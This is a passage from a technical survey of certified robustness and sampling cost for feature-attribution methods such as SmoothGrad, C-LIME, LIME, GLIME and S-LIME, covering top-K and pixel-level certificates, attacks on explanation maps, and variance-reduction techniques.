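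Sparsified SmoothGrad removes the gradients' scale. For each noisy copy, it gives a score of 1 to the pixels in the top fraction τ and 0 to the rest. It then averages these scores, so a pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it was in the top fraction. Pixels that consistently rank high score near 1, however large the most extreme gradient is.

Results from a relaxed version support this explanation. This version keeps the scaled values of the pixels in the top fraction but can clip the largest ones to 1. Without clipping, the certificates were again almost vacuous. Clipping only the top 1% made them nearly as good as those for the version that uses only zeros and ones.

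Unlike LIME's feature selection, this selection does not make the expected explanation jump, because the averaging comes afterwards.

Levine and colleagues also prove that if a pixel's median rank over the noisy copies is within the top fraction τ, its rank in the expected map at the changed input is at most τd/F, where F is the left-hand side of the finite-sample condition for a score of ½. The scores add up to τd, so fewer than τd/F pixels can score above F. With 8,192 samples and ρ = 0.1σ, F is 0.36, so a pixel whose median rank is in the top 10% is guaranteed with 95% confidence to stay in the top 28%.

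Sparsified SmoothGrad gains its certificate by giving up some fidelity to the model. For a linear model with coefficients 1, 0.9 and 0.01, it returns (1, 0, 0) if τ selects one feature and (1, 1, 0) if τ selects two. The second feature therefore looks either as unimportant as the third or as important as the first. The map also loses the signs. The certificate does not carry over to ordinary SmoothGrad, because the two maps can rank the features differently.

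C-LIME users can get a certificate in the same way, since the result holds for any score between 0 and 1. They would run C-LIME at each noisy copy of x, mark the top features, and average the marks. With 1,000 noisy copies and 1,000 queries per run, this takes a million queries per explanation.

### The ImageNet certificates and the CIFAR-10 attack

Levine and colleagues calculated certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with K set to 20% of the values and ρ = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They plotted the level of overlap that 60% of the photographs reached. By this measure, Sparsified SmoothGrad had considerably larger certificates than scaled SmoothGrad.

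However, a ρ of 0.03 allows an adversary to change only about 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one intensity level each. Like the Lipschitz bound, these certificates cover only tiny changes to an image.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested larger changes, using 144 images and a ResNet-18. It measured how many of the top quarter of the pixels stayed there under a top-k attack of up to 20 steps from up to five random starting points.

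Sparsified SmoothGrad assigns each feature a zero or one at each noisy copy, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker. Levine and colleagues therefore attacked the relaxed version, with τ = 0.1 and 1% clipping. The relaxed version resisted the attack significantly better than SmoothGrad with the same number of samples, and about as well as averaging squared gradients.

Squared gradients achieved this tie with practically no certificate on ImageNet, so a poor certificate does not imply that an explanation is easy to attack. The certificates for the relaxed version were also loose at the distances tested. The attack may have made all the methods look more robust than they are, because it searched on a separately trained network with smooth activations and used only 512 samples against maps with 8,192.

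In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Levine and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on its predictions. This barely protected its plain-gradient explanations. After an attack, 58.5% of the top pixels stayed on top, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training directly against attacks on the explanation raised this share above 80%, but without a certificate.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, 2021) extend top-K certificates to other measures of input change, including the largest change to any pixel. Their method scores each pixel by its rank in each noisy copy and averages the scores. They report a tighter bound than Levine and colleagues' and about 10% better robustness in experiments. With very few samples, their top pixels were twice as robust.

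The noise used for this certification depends on the kind of change the user wants to guard against. For a per-pixel limit on changes to a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise density is proportional to exp(−|t|¹²) after scaling, so the noise is close to uniform. The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME does not hold for such noise.

### Certificates for single pixels

A certificate for the top K gives one number for the whole image and does not identify the pixels that are safe. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

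1. Add noise to the image n times and explain each noisy copy.
2. At each copy, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if the data show, with high confidence, that the pixel gets it in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. Here τ is a threshold for agreement, no longer the fraction of pixels selected.
4. Leave the other pixels uncertified.

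The certificate holds for input changes up to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ). In most of the experiments, σ was 0.15 and τ was 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.10. At that distance, a share of 0.75 can fall to 0.50, so a certified pixel keeps its label in the majority of noisy copies. In its theorem, the paper makes the slightly stronger claim that the certified label itself stays the same. But a pixel whose share drops from 0.76 to 0.51 falls below the 0.75 threshold, so certifying again at the changed input would leave it uncertified.

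Anani and colleagues used 100 samples and a failure probability of 0.001. By our calculation, a single pixel then needs the same label in at least 89 of the 100 copies to be certified. If the failure probability has to cover all 50,176 pixels together, a simple correction raises this to 96. No method had any certified pixels when they set τ to 0.95, because even perfect agreement is not enough evidence at that threshold. A pixel with a true share of 0.95 gets the same label in all 100 copies with probability 0.006, which is above the allowed 0.001.

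The experiments covered 12 explanation methods, 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. Two methods gave the best balance of robustness and fidelity: LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and RISE, which averages the network's outputs over random masks. Both located the correct object well in a grid of four photographs, and the network's confidence fell quickly as their certified pixels were removed. RISE used 6,000 masks per explanation, so explaining 100 noisy copies of a photograph takes 600,000 model evaluations.

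Plain pixel gradients had almost no certified pixels. This matters for SmoothGrad because Sparsified SmoothGrad labels the top gradients at each noisy copy. If the noise completely reshuffled the ranking, each pixel would be in the top half in about 50% of the copies, well short of 75%. The result is compatible with the larger ImageNet certificates from 2019, which covered a radius of only 0.03, used 8,192 samples, and counted how many top pixels remained on top without identifying them.

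A poor attribution method can still have a high percentage of certified pixels. A method that ranks pixels at random leaves each pixel outside the top 5% in 95% of the noisy copies, so with enough samples the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. Anani and colleagues observed a similar problem on convolutional networks, where gradients taken at the final layer had the highest certification rates but produced almost constant grid patterns that located the object no better than chance. Users should therefore look at the pixels certified as important and check their fidelity separately.

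### When the change is to the features shown

Some certificates described as "stability guarantees" concern whether the model's prediction stays the same as more features are revealed, rather than whether the same features stay on top. The input's values are fixed, and the model is first given only the highlighted features.

Multiplicative Smoothing, from Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, replaces the classifier with an average over random masks, each of which keeps a feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature changes the result only in the masks that keep it, so each class probability moves by at most λ. The gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, which means that the prediction survives the addition of up to

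$$r = \frac{\text{top probability} - \text{second probability}}{2\lambda}$$

features. With λ = 1/4 and a gap of 0.9, r is 1.8, so the certificate covers one added feature. It can never cover more than two at this λ, even if the model is completely certain. In the ImageNet experiments, a feature was one of 64 patches. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but reduces the classifier's accuracy, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier only.

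In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) estimate, without smoothing, how often the prediction stays the same when random sets of up to r features are added to the explanation. To estimate this share within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, or 738 when ε and δ are both 0.05. On image models, the prediction stayed the same more often for LIME and SHAP explanations than for gradient-based ones.

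Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify that *every* addition is harmless, which takes only 59 samples at the same settings. If all 59 leave the prediction unchanged, the user can conclude that at most 5% of additions would change it. A harmful addition may still exist, and an adversary could look for it, so the certificate is weaker than its name suggests.

A ranking can pass this kind of test and still be fragile. Suppose two features carry the same information, and a tiny change in the input switches the top feature from one to the other. Either feature alone may be enough for the prediction, so both explanations can pass. Conversely, an explanation that always highlights the same irrelevant feature has a robust ranking but may not preserve the prediction.

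*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certification to attention heads in transformer networks, certifying which inputs a head weights most. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) extends it to classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the features. Its certificate gives a minimum number of altered features that will appear among the highest-ranked ones when an attacker changes the prediction while trying to keep the explanation the same.

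## What the samples cost and how to need fewer

Every noisy copy has to go through the model, so an explanation takes more computation as the sample size grows. For each copy, SmoothGrad runs a forward pass to get the output and a backward pass to get the gradient. C-LIME runs only the forward passes, then fits one regression to all the outputs. A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the input takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a SmoothGrad sample takes about twice as much computation as a C-LIME sample.

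The table converts three sample sizes into time and money. It assumes a computer that runs 1,000 forward passes per second and a paid interface that charges a tenth of a cent per query. Both are illustrative round numbers, and the results scale in proportion to them.

| Samples | SmoothGrad, forward passes or equivalent | SmoothGrad, time | C-LIME, queries | C-LIME, fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 50 | $0.05 |
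| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 seconds | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 16 seconds | 8,192 | $8.19 |

These amounts are small for one explanation but not for a whole portfolio. At 1,000 samples each, explaining 10,000 loan decisions takes 5.6 hours with SmoothGrad or costs $10,000 with C-LIME.

Equal sample sizes do not give equal accuracy, though. On a quadratic model with 15 features, C-LIME needs 9.5 times as many samples as SmoothGrad for the same accuracy, so it still takes nearly five times as much compute. In the earlier example with a steep rise, SmoothGrad needed 12,000 samples and C-LIME 300, so SmoothGrad took 80 times as much compute.

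C-LIME also has an advantage when the user wants to explain several classes, because one set of queries returns the scores of every class and only the regression has to be repeated. SmoothGrad needs a separate backward pass for each class, so explaining ten classes takes about 11 passes per noisy copy. Both methods are linear in the model, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that this saves computation. A user who has the explanations of two class scores can subtract one from the other to explain the difference between the scores, without new samples.

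### Grouping features

With 15 features and 1,000 samples, the C-LIME regression takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, which is negligible compared with the queries. But if the features are the raw pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image, C-LIME needs at least 150,529 queries. At that minimum, the table of noise values has 22.7 billion entries, or about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the network needs 4 billion multiplications per image, solving the regression would take more arithmetic than all the queries.

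Using the covariance formula directly instead of regression doesn't help. Even for a linear model, the estimate's error is √((d + 1)/n) times the length of the explanation. With 8,192 samples of the image, the error is 4.3 times as long as the explanation.

Image versions of LIME therefore group pixels into patches. With 100 patches, 101 queries are enough to determine the coefficients. C-LIME can group pixels too, by adding the same random value to every pixel in a patch. The theory then applies with the patches as features, so the robustness guarantee covers only changes that brighten or darken whole patches.

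Grouping is just as useful for text, especially with language models priced by the token. The classifier of pathology reports mentioned earlier read up to 3,000 tokens per report and needed about 50,000 LIME samples. Sending that many full-length prompts to a language model would use up to 150 million tokens per report, or $150 at an assumed price of $1 per million. If the user groups the tokens into 100 sentences, and n falls in proportion to the number of features as it does for C-LIME, about 1,700 prompts would be enough, at a cost of about $5. The C-LIME scaling is only a rough guide for text LIME.

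### Why standard LIME needs more samples

To explain an image, the LIME package by default creates 1,000 altered copies of it, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). In each copy, every patch has a 50% chance of keeping its pixels; otherwise, the patch's average colour replaces them.

Losing half the patches can hide what the model responds to. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate the expected explanation of a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p patches and losing any one of them makes the output 0, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), or 0.002 for ten patches. Only one altered copy in 1,024 shows all ten, so in 38% of runs with 1,000 samples, no random copy contains the complete shape.

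Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the tiny sample weights described earlier. They ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches. At the default kernel width of 0.25, the average overlap between seeds was only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 patches. Removing the weights made LIME more stable, while removing only the ridge penalty helped little.

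Their alternative, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling. If κ is the kernel width and d the number of patches, it works as follows:

1. LIME draws its copies uniformly and multiplies each squared error by the copy's weight.
2. Drawing the copies with a probability proportional to their weight, and then counting them all equally, gives the same average error up to a constant factor Z, the average weight.
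3. For the weights that Tan and colleagues use, this amounts to keeping each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/κ²)). This version is called GLIME-Binomial.

With 20 patches and κ = 0.25, Z is about one millionth. On average, 1,000 LIME samples therefore have a total weight of about 0.001, compared with a penalty of strength 1, while 1,000 GLIME samples have a total weight of 1,000. Both methods approach the same explanation as n grows, but LIME needs about a million times as many samples before the penalty becomes negligible.

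Tan and colleagues report that GLIME gives stable explanations with only 200–400 samples. Most LIME users should not expect such a large reduction, because the experiments used the straight-line distance between copies. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the package's default for images is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of zeros and ones. With that default, a copy with half its patches missing still has a weight of 0.50, so tiny weights are not the problem.

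GLIME-Binomial's stability at κ = 0.25 is also less impressive than it looks, because the sampling almost never removes a patch. By the formula in step 3, a patch disappears from a given copy with a probability of one in nine million. With 20 patches and 1,000 samples, every copy would be identical to the original in 99.8% of runs, so the explanations would agree trivially. At κ = 0.5, where patches disappear 1.8% of the time, the overlap between seeds was 0.60 with 128 samples and 0.77 with 1,024.

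The GLIME-Gauss results are more relevant to C-LIME because both methods use Gaussian noise and constant weights. The overlap between GLIME-Gauss runs was about 0.87 with 128 samples and 0.91 with 1,024, at every width from 0.25 to 5. At an overlap of 0.91, two runs share about 19 of their top 20 patches.

More samples cannot fix LIME's dependence on the replacement colour. When Tan and colleagues replaced missing patches with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the average colour, the overlap between the resulting explanations stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Sampling with Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it doesn't require a replacement colour.

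A user with gradient access may not need image LIME's queries. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth models, image LIME's output is similar to Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. Integrated Gradients only needs gradients along one line of images, but the robustness results for C-LIME do not cover it.

### Sample bounds for LIME

Tan and colleagues prove sample-size bounds for LIME and GLIME-Binomial, but their paper gives two different bounds for LIME. The exponents in the main text are much larger than those in the appendix, and the proof supports the appendix. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound for LIME with cosine weights and no penalty. The table omits the constants, the factor of 1/ε² and the logarithm that appear in all the bounds.

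| Method | Bound grows with | Value for 20 patches, κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, straight-line distance, main text of Tan and colleagues | d⁹ · 2^(8d) · exp(8/κ²) | 3 × 10¹¹⁵ |
| LIME, straight-line distance, appendix | d⁵ · 2^(4d) · exp(4/κ²) | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |
| LIME, cosine distance, Garreau and Mardaoui | d⁷ · exp(4/κ²) | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ · exp(4/κ²) | 2 × 10³⁴ |

None of these numbers is useful for choosing a sample size. The bound for GLIME-Binomial exceeds the 200–400 samples used in the experiments by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow.

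Tan and colleagues' bounds give only a sufficient number of samples for each method, which does not prove their conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME. The small total weight of LIME's samples is better evidence for that conclusion, at least when the fit includes a penalty. The cosine bound lacks the factor 2^(4d), which suggests that the choice of distance matters as much as the choice between LIME and GLIME.

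### Stopping once the ranking is settled

A fixed sample size wastes queries on easy inputs and can be too small for hard ones. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) lets the sample size depend on the input. It selects features with LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty. LASSO adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the fit has not yet explained.

At each step, S-LIME tests whether the best candidate would probably beat the runner-up again in a repeated run. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their estimated correlations and v the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions across samples. S-LIME accepts the choice if

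$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}},$$

where z_α is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor of 2 accounts for the sampling error in the repeated run as well as in the current one. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make the observed gap significant and starts again with that many. For example, if the gap corresponds to z = 0.8 at 1,000 samples, the next run uses 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)² ≈ 4,230.

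This loop would run forever if two features were equally important, so the user also sets a maximum. The table gives the average overlap over 20 repetitions, always with 1,000 samples for LIME.

| Input | Maximum for S-LIME | Top feature, LIME | Top feature, S-LIME | Top five, LIME | Top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer record, random forest | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
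| First patient, sepsis network | 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Second patient, sepsis network | 100,000 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The sepsis network's input is 25 measurements at 24 points in time, so LIME has to fit 600 features with only 1,000 samples. S-LIME could use up to 100 times as many samples, so the table does not show that its stopping rule works better than raising n. Tan and colleagues note that the improvement requires substantially more computation time. S-LIME saves samples only in comparison with using the maximum for every input.

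Its guarantee is also limited, because the test relies on the normal approximation and compares only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou, Hooker and Wang describe a correction for comparing all the candidates, but leave it out of their experiments because they saw no loss without it. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that a gap produced by chance will pass. Even a correct result concerns only the order in which features enter the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the coefficients are within a tolerance ε or that the explanation is robust to changes in the input.

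### Paired noise

Each noise vector z can serve twice, once for the copy x + σz and once for x − σz. For some models, this removes the sampling error completely. Take a quadratic model f(x) = ½xᵀHx + bᵀx, with a symmetric matrix H:

1. Its gradient at x + σz is Hx + b + σHz.
2. Its gradient at x − σz is Hx + b − σHz.
3. The average of the two is Hx + b, which is exactly the expected explanation.

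A single pair is therefore enough for SmoothGrad, while independent samples leave an error of about σ‖H‖/√n. Pairing also helps C-LIME. The curved part of the model adds the same amount to the output at both copies, so it cancels in the regression, and d pairs in different directions give the exact answer. With 15 features, that takes 30 queries. In the earlier example with σ = 1, 1,000 unpaired queries still left an error of 0.097.

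In real networks, which are not quadratic, the gain from pairing depends on how the gradient varies around x. For a single ReLU unit, paired noise gives the exact average gradient at the kink. Pairing reduces the variance by 19% one noise width away and by 2% two noise widths away. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, pairing is worse than independent noise, because both copies have the same gradient and the second adds no information.

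Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* that paired noise generally performed worse than other ways of reducing variance. They estimated gradients of smoothed functions from outputs alone, in tasks such as sorting, finding shortest paths and rendering images. The original functions are not differentiable, so the result should concern users of tree ensembles and label-only interfaces more than users of smooth networks.

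Pairing saves samples for a particular SmoothGrad explanation if the variance of the pair averages is less than half the variance of the individual gradients, which a pilot run can check.

Pairing z with −z does not change the expected explanation or its Lipschitz constant, because −z has the same distribution as z. But the two copies in a pair are not independent, so the worst-case sample bounds apply to the number of pairs. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1M takes 1,190 independent gradients without pairing and 1,190 pairs, or 2,380 gradients, with it. For the same reason, the user should calculate standard errors from the pair averages.

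### Baselines and evenly spread noise

Petersen and colleagues also reduce variance by subtracting a baseline from the outputs before multiplying them by the noise. The baseline can be f(x) or, for each copy, the average output of the other copies. This helps a lot when a user applies the covariance formula directly, because a large constant output would otherwise cause a large error. It doesn't help C-LIME, because C-LIME's regression already removes the constant and linear parts of the output.

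Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling replaces independent noise with values spread evenly over the distribution. With one feature, the user can divide the normal distribution into 50 slices of equal probability and draw one noise value from each. For a ReLU unit, only the slice that contains the kink can cause an error, so the standard deviation of the explanation is at most 0.01. With 50 independent draws, the standard deviation is 0.07 when the input is at the kink, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,500 draws.

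The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Dividing each of 15 features in half creates 32,768 regions, far more than a typical number of samples can cover. Randomised versions of the method keep the expected explanation the same, but their samples depend on each other, so the usual bounds and standard errors no longer apply. A user can instead repeat the calculation with, say, ten independently randomised sets and estimate the error from how much the results differ.

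Another option is to use Laplace noise. Petersen and colleagues note that every sample then contributes equally to the gradient estimate, which reduces variance. But this method estimates the gradient of a differently smoothed model, and an ordinary C-LIME regression on Laplace noise does not give that gradient.

### Smooth activations instead of sampling

Some models need no sampling at all. For a single ReLU unit f(x) = max(0, wᵀx), the gradient at a noisy copy a is w if wᵀa is positive and zero otherwise. Since wᵀa is Gaussian with mean wᵀx and standard deviation σ‖w‖, the expected explanation is

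$$E[\nabla f(a)] = w\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^T x}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

By linearity, the expected explanation of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is the weighted sum of such terms. A user can calculate it in one forward and one backward pass without sampling error, and the robustness guarantee still holds.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, apply a similar idea to deep networks. They replace every ReLU with a softplus, ln(1 + exp(βt))/β, only when computing the explanation. The softplus rounds off the kink, and a smaller β makes it rounder. Its slope is the logistic curve, which closely resembles Φ. They prove that for a single unit, this replacement is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and nearly Gaussian noise. To match a noise width of σ, β should be about 1.74/(σ‖w‖), which gives a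 slope within 0.014 of the exact Φ. Using the same β for all units therefore corresponds to a different noise width for each length of w.

Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that the explanation matched that of an unrelated image, while the network's output hardly changed. Lowering β in the softplus version or increasing σ in SmoothGrad brought the original explanation back. Both methods were also substantially more robust to direct attacks than the unsmoothed ones, and about equally so. The softplus version needed one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needed 10 to 50 of each.

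Softplus units match SmoothGrad only approximately in deep networks, where Dombrowski and colleagues claim only that the maps look similar. After the first layer, the noise is no longer Gaussian, and smoothing each unit separately ignores how the units' inputs vary together. For example, suppose a network applies the ReLU several times in a row to a single feature. The extra layers change nothing because max(0, x) is never negative, so SmoothGrad gives 1/2 at x = 0 for any number of layers. With softplus units, the gradient at x = 0 is 1/2 for one layer, 1/3 for two, 1/4 for three and 1/11 for ten, whatever the value of β.

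According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, SmoothGrad is implementation invariant, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. The softplus version lacks this property. A reviewer of the softplus paper, published at NeurIPS 2019, asked whether an explanation computed with different activations still explains the original network. The concern is justified, because in the earlier example smoother activations cut a trained ResNet50's accuracy to that of guessing. A user should at least check that the modified network makes the same predictions as the original, and compare a few of its explanations with SmoothGrad's at a large n.

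Dombrowski and colleagues prove a robustness result for softplus networks that limits how much the gradient's direction can change between inputs with exactly the same output. The limit is proportional to β, but it contains an unspecified constant that depends on the network's weights. It also uses the distance between the inputs along the surface of constant output, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance between them. The result therefore cannot replace the bound on L.

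A developer who can still train the model can avoid the mismatch between the two networks. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) builds the smoothing into training by using softplus units, penalising large weights and reducing the second derivatives at the data points, so the network that makes the predictions is also the one being explained. SmoothGrad then needs fewer samples too. For small σ, its sampling error is proportional to the size of the second derivatives, so halving them reduces the required n by a factor of four.

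### Learned approximations

A developer who has to explain millions of inputs can train a second network to predict the explanations. The training examples can be very noisy, because the best prediction under a squared-error loss is the average of the possible targets. Even SmoothGrad explanations computed from a single noisy copy of each input therefore train the network to predict the expected explanation. Once trained, it needs one forward pass per explanation. However, the original guarantees no longer apply. There is no guaranteed limit on the network's error for a particular input, and the robustness of its explanations depends on its Lipschitz constant.

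It is safer to train a small network g to imitate the model's outputs and use it only to reduce the number of expensive samples. By linearity,

$$SG^{f}(x) = SG^{g}(x) + E[\nabla f(a) - \nabla g(a)]$$

The user estimates the first term from many samples of the small network and the second from far fewer samples of both. In the earlier example, where the gradients scattered by five times the length of the explanation, reducing the error to 10% took 2,500 samples. If the difference between the two gradients scatters only 30% as much, about 250 samples of the large model and 25,000 of the small one give the same accuracy. If the small network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the formula above gives the first term exactly, and 225 samples of the large model are enough.

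The same method works for C-LIME with a paid interface. The user subtracts the small network's outputs from the model's, fits the regression to the differences, and adds the small network's explanation. For models without jumps, both versions keep the expected explanation and its Lipschitz constant, however badly the small network approximates the model. A bad approximation only makes the differences vary more, which the user can measure in a pilot run before paying for the full sample.
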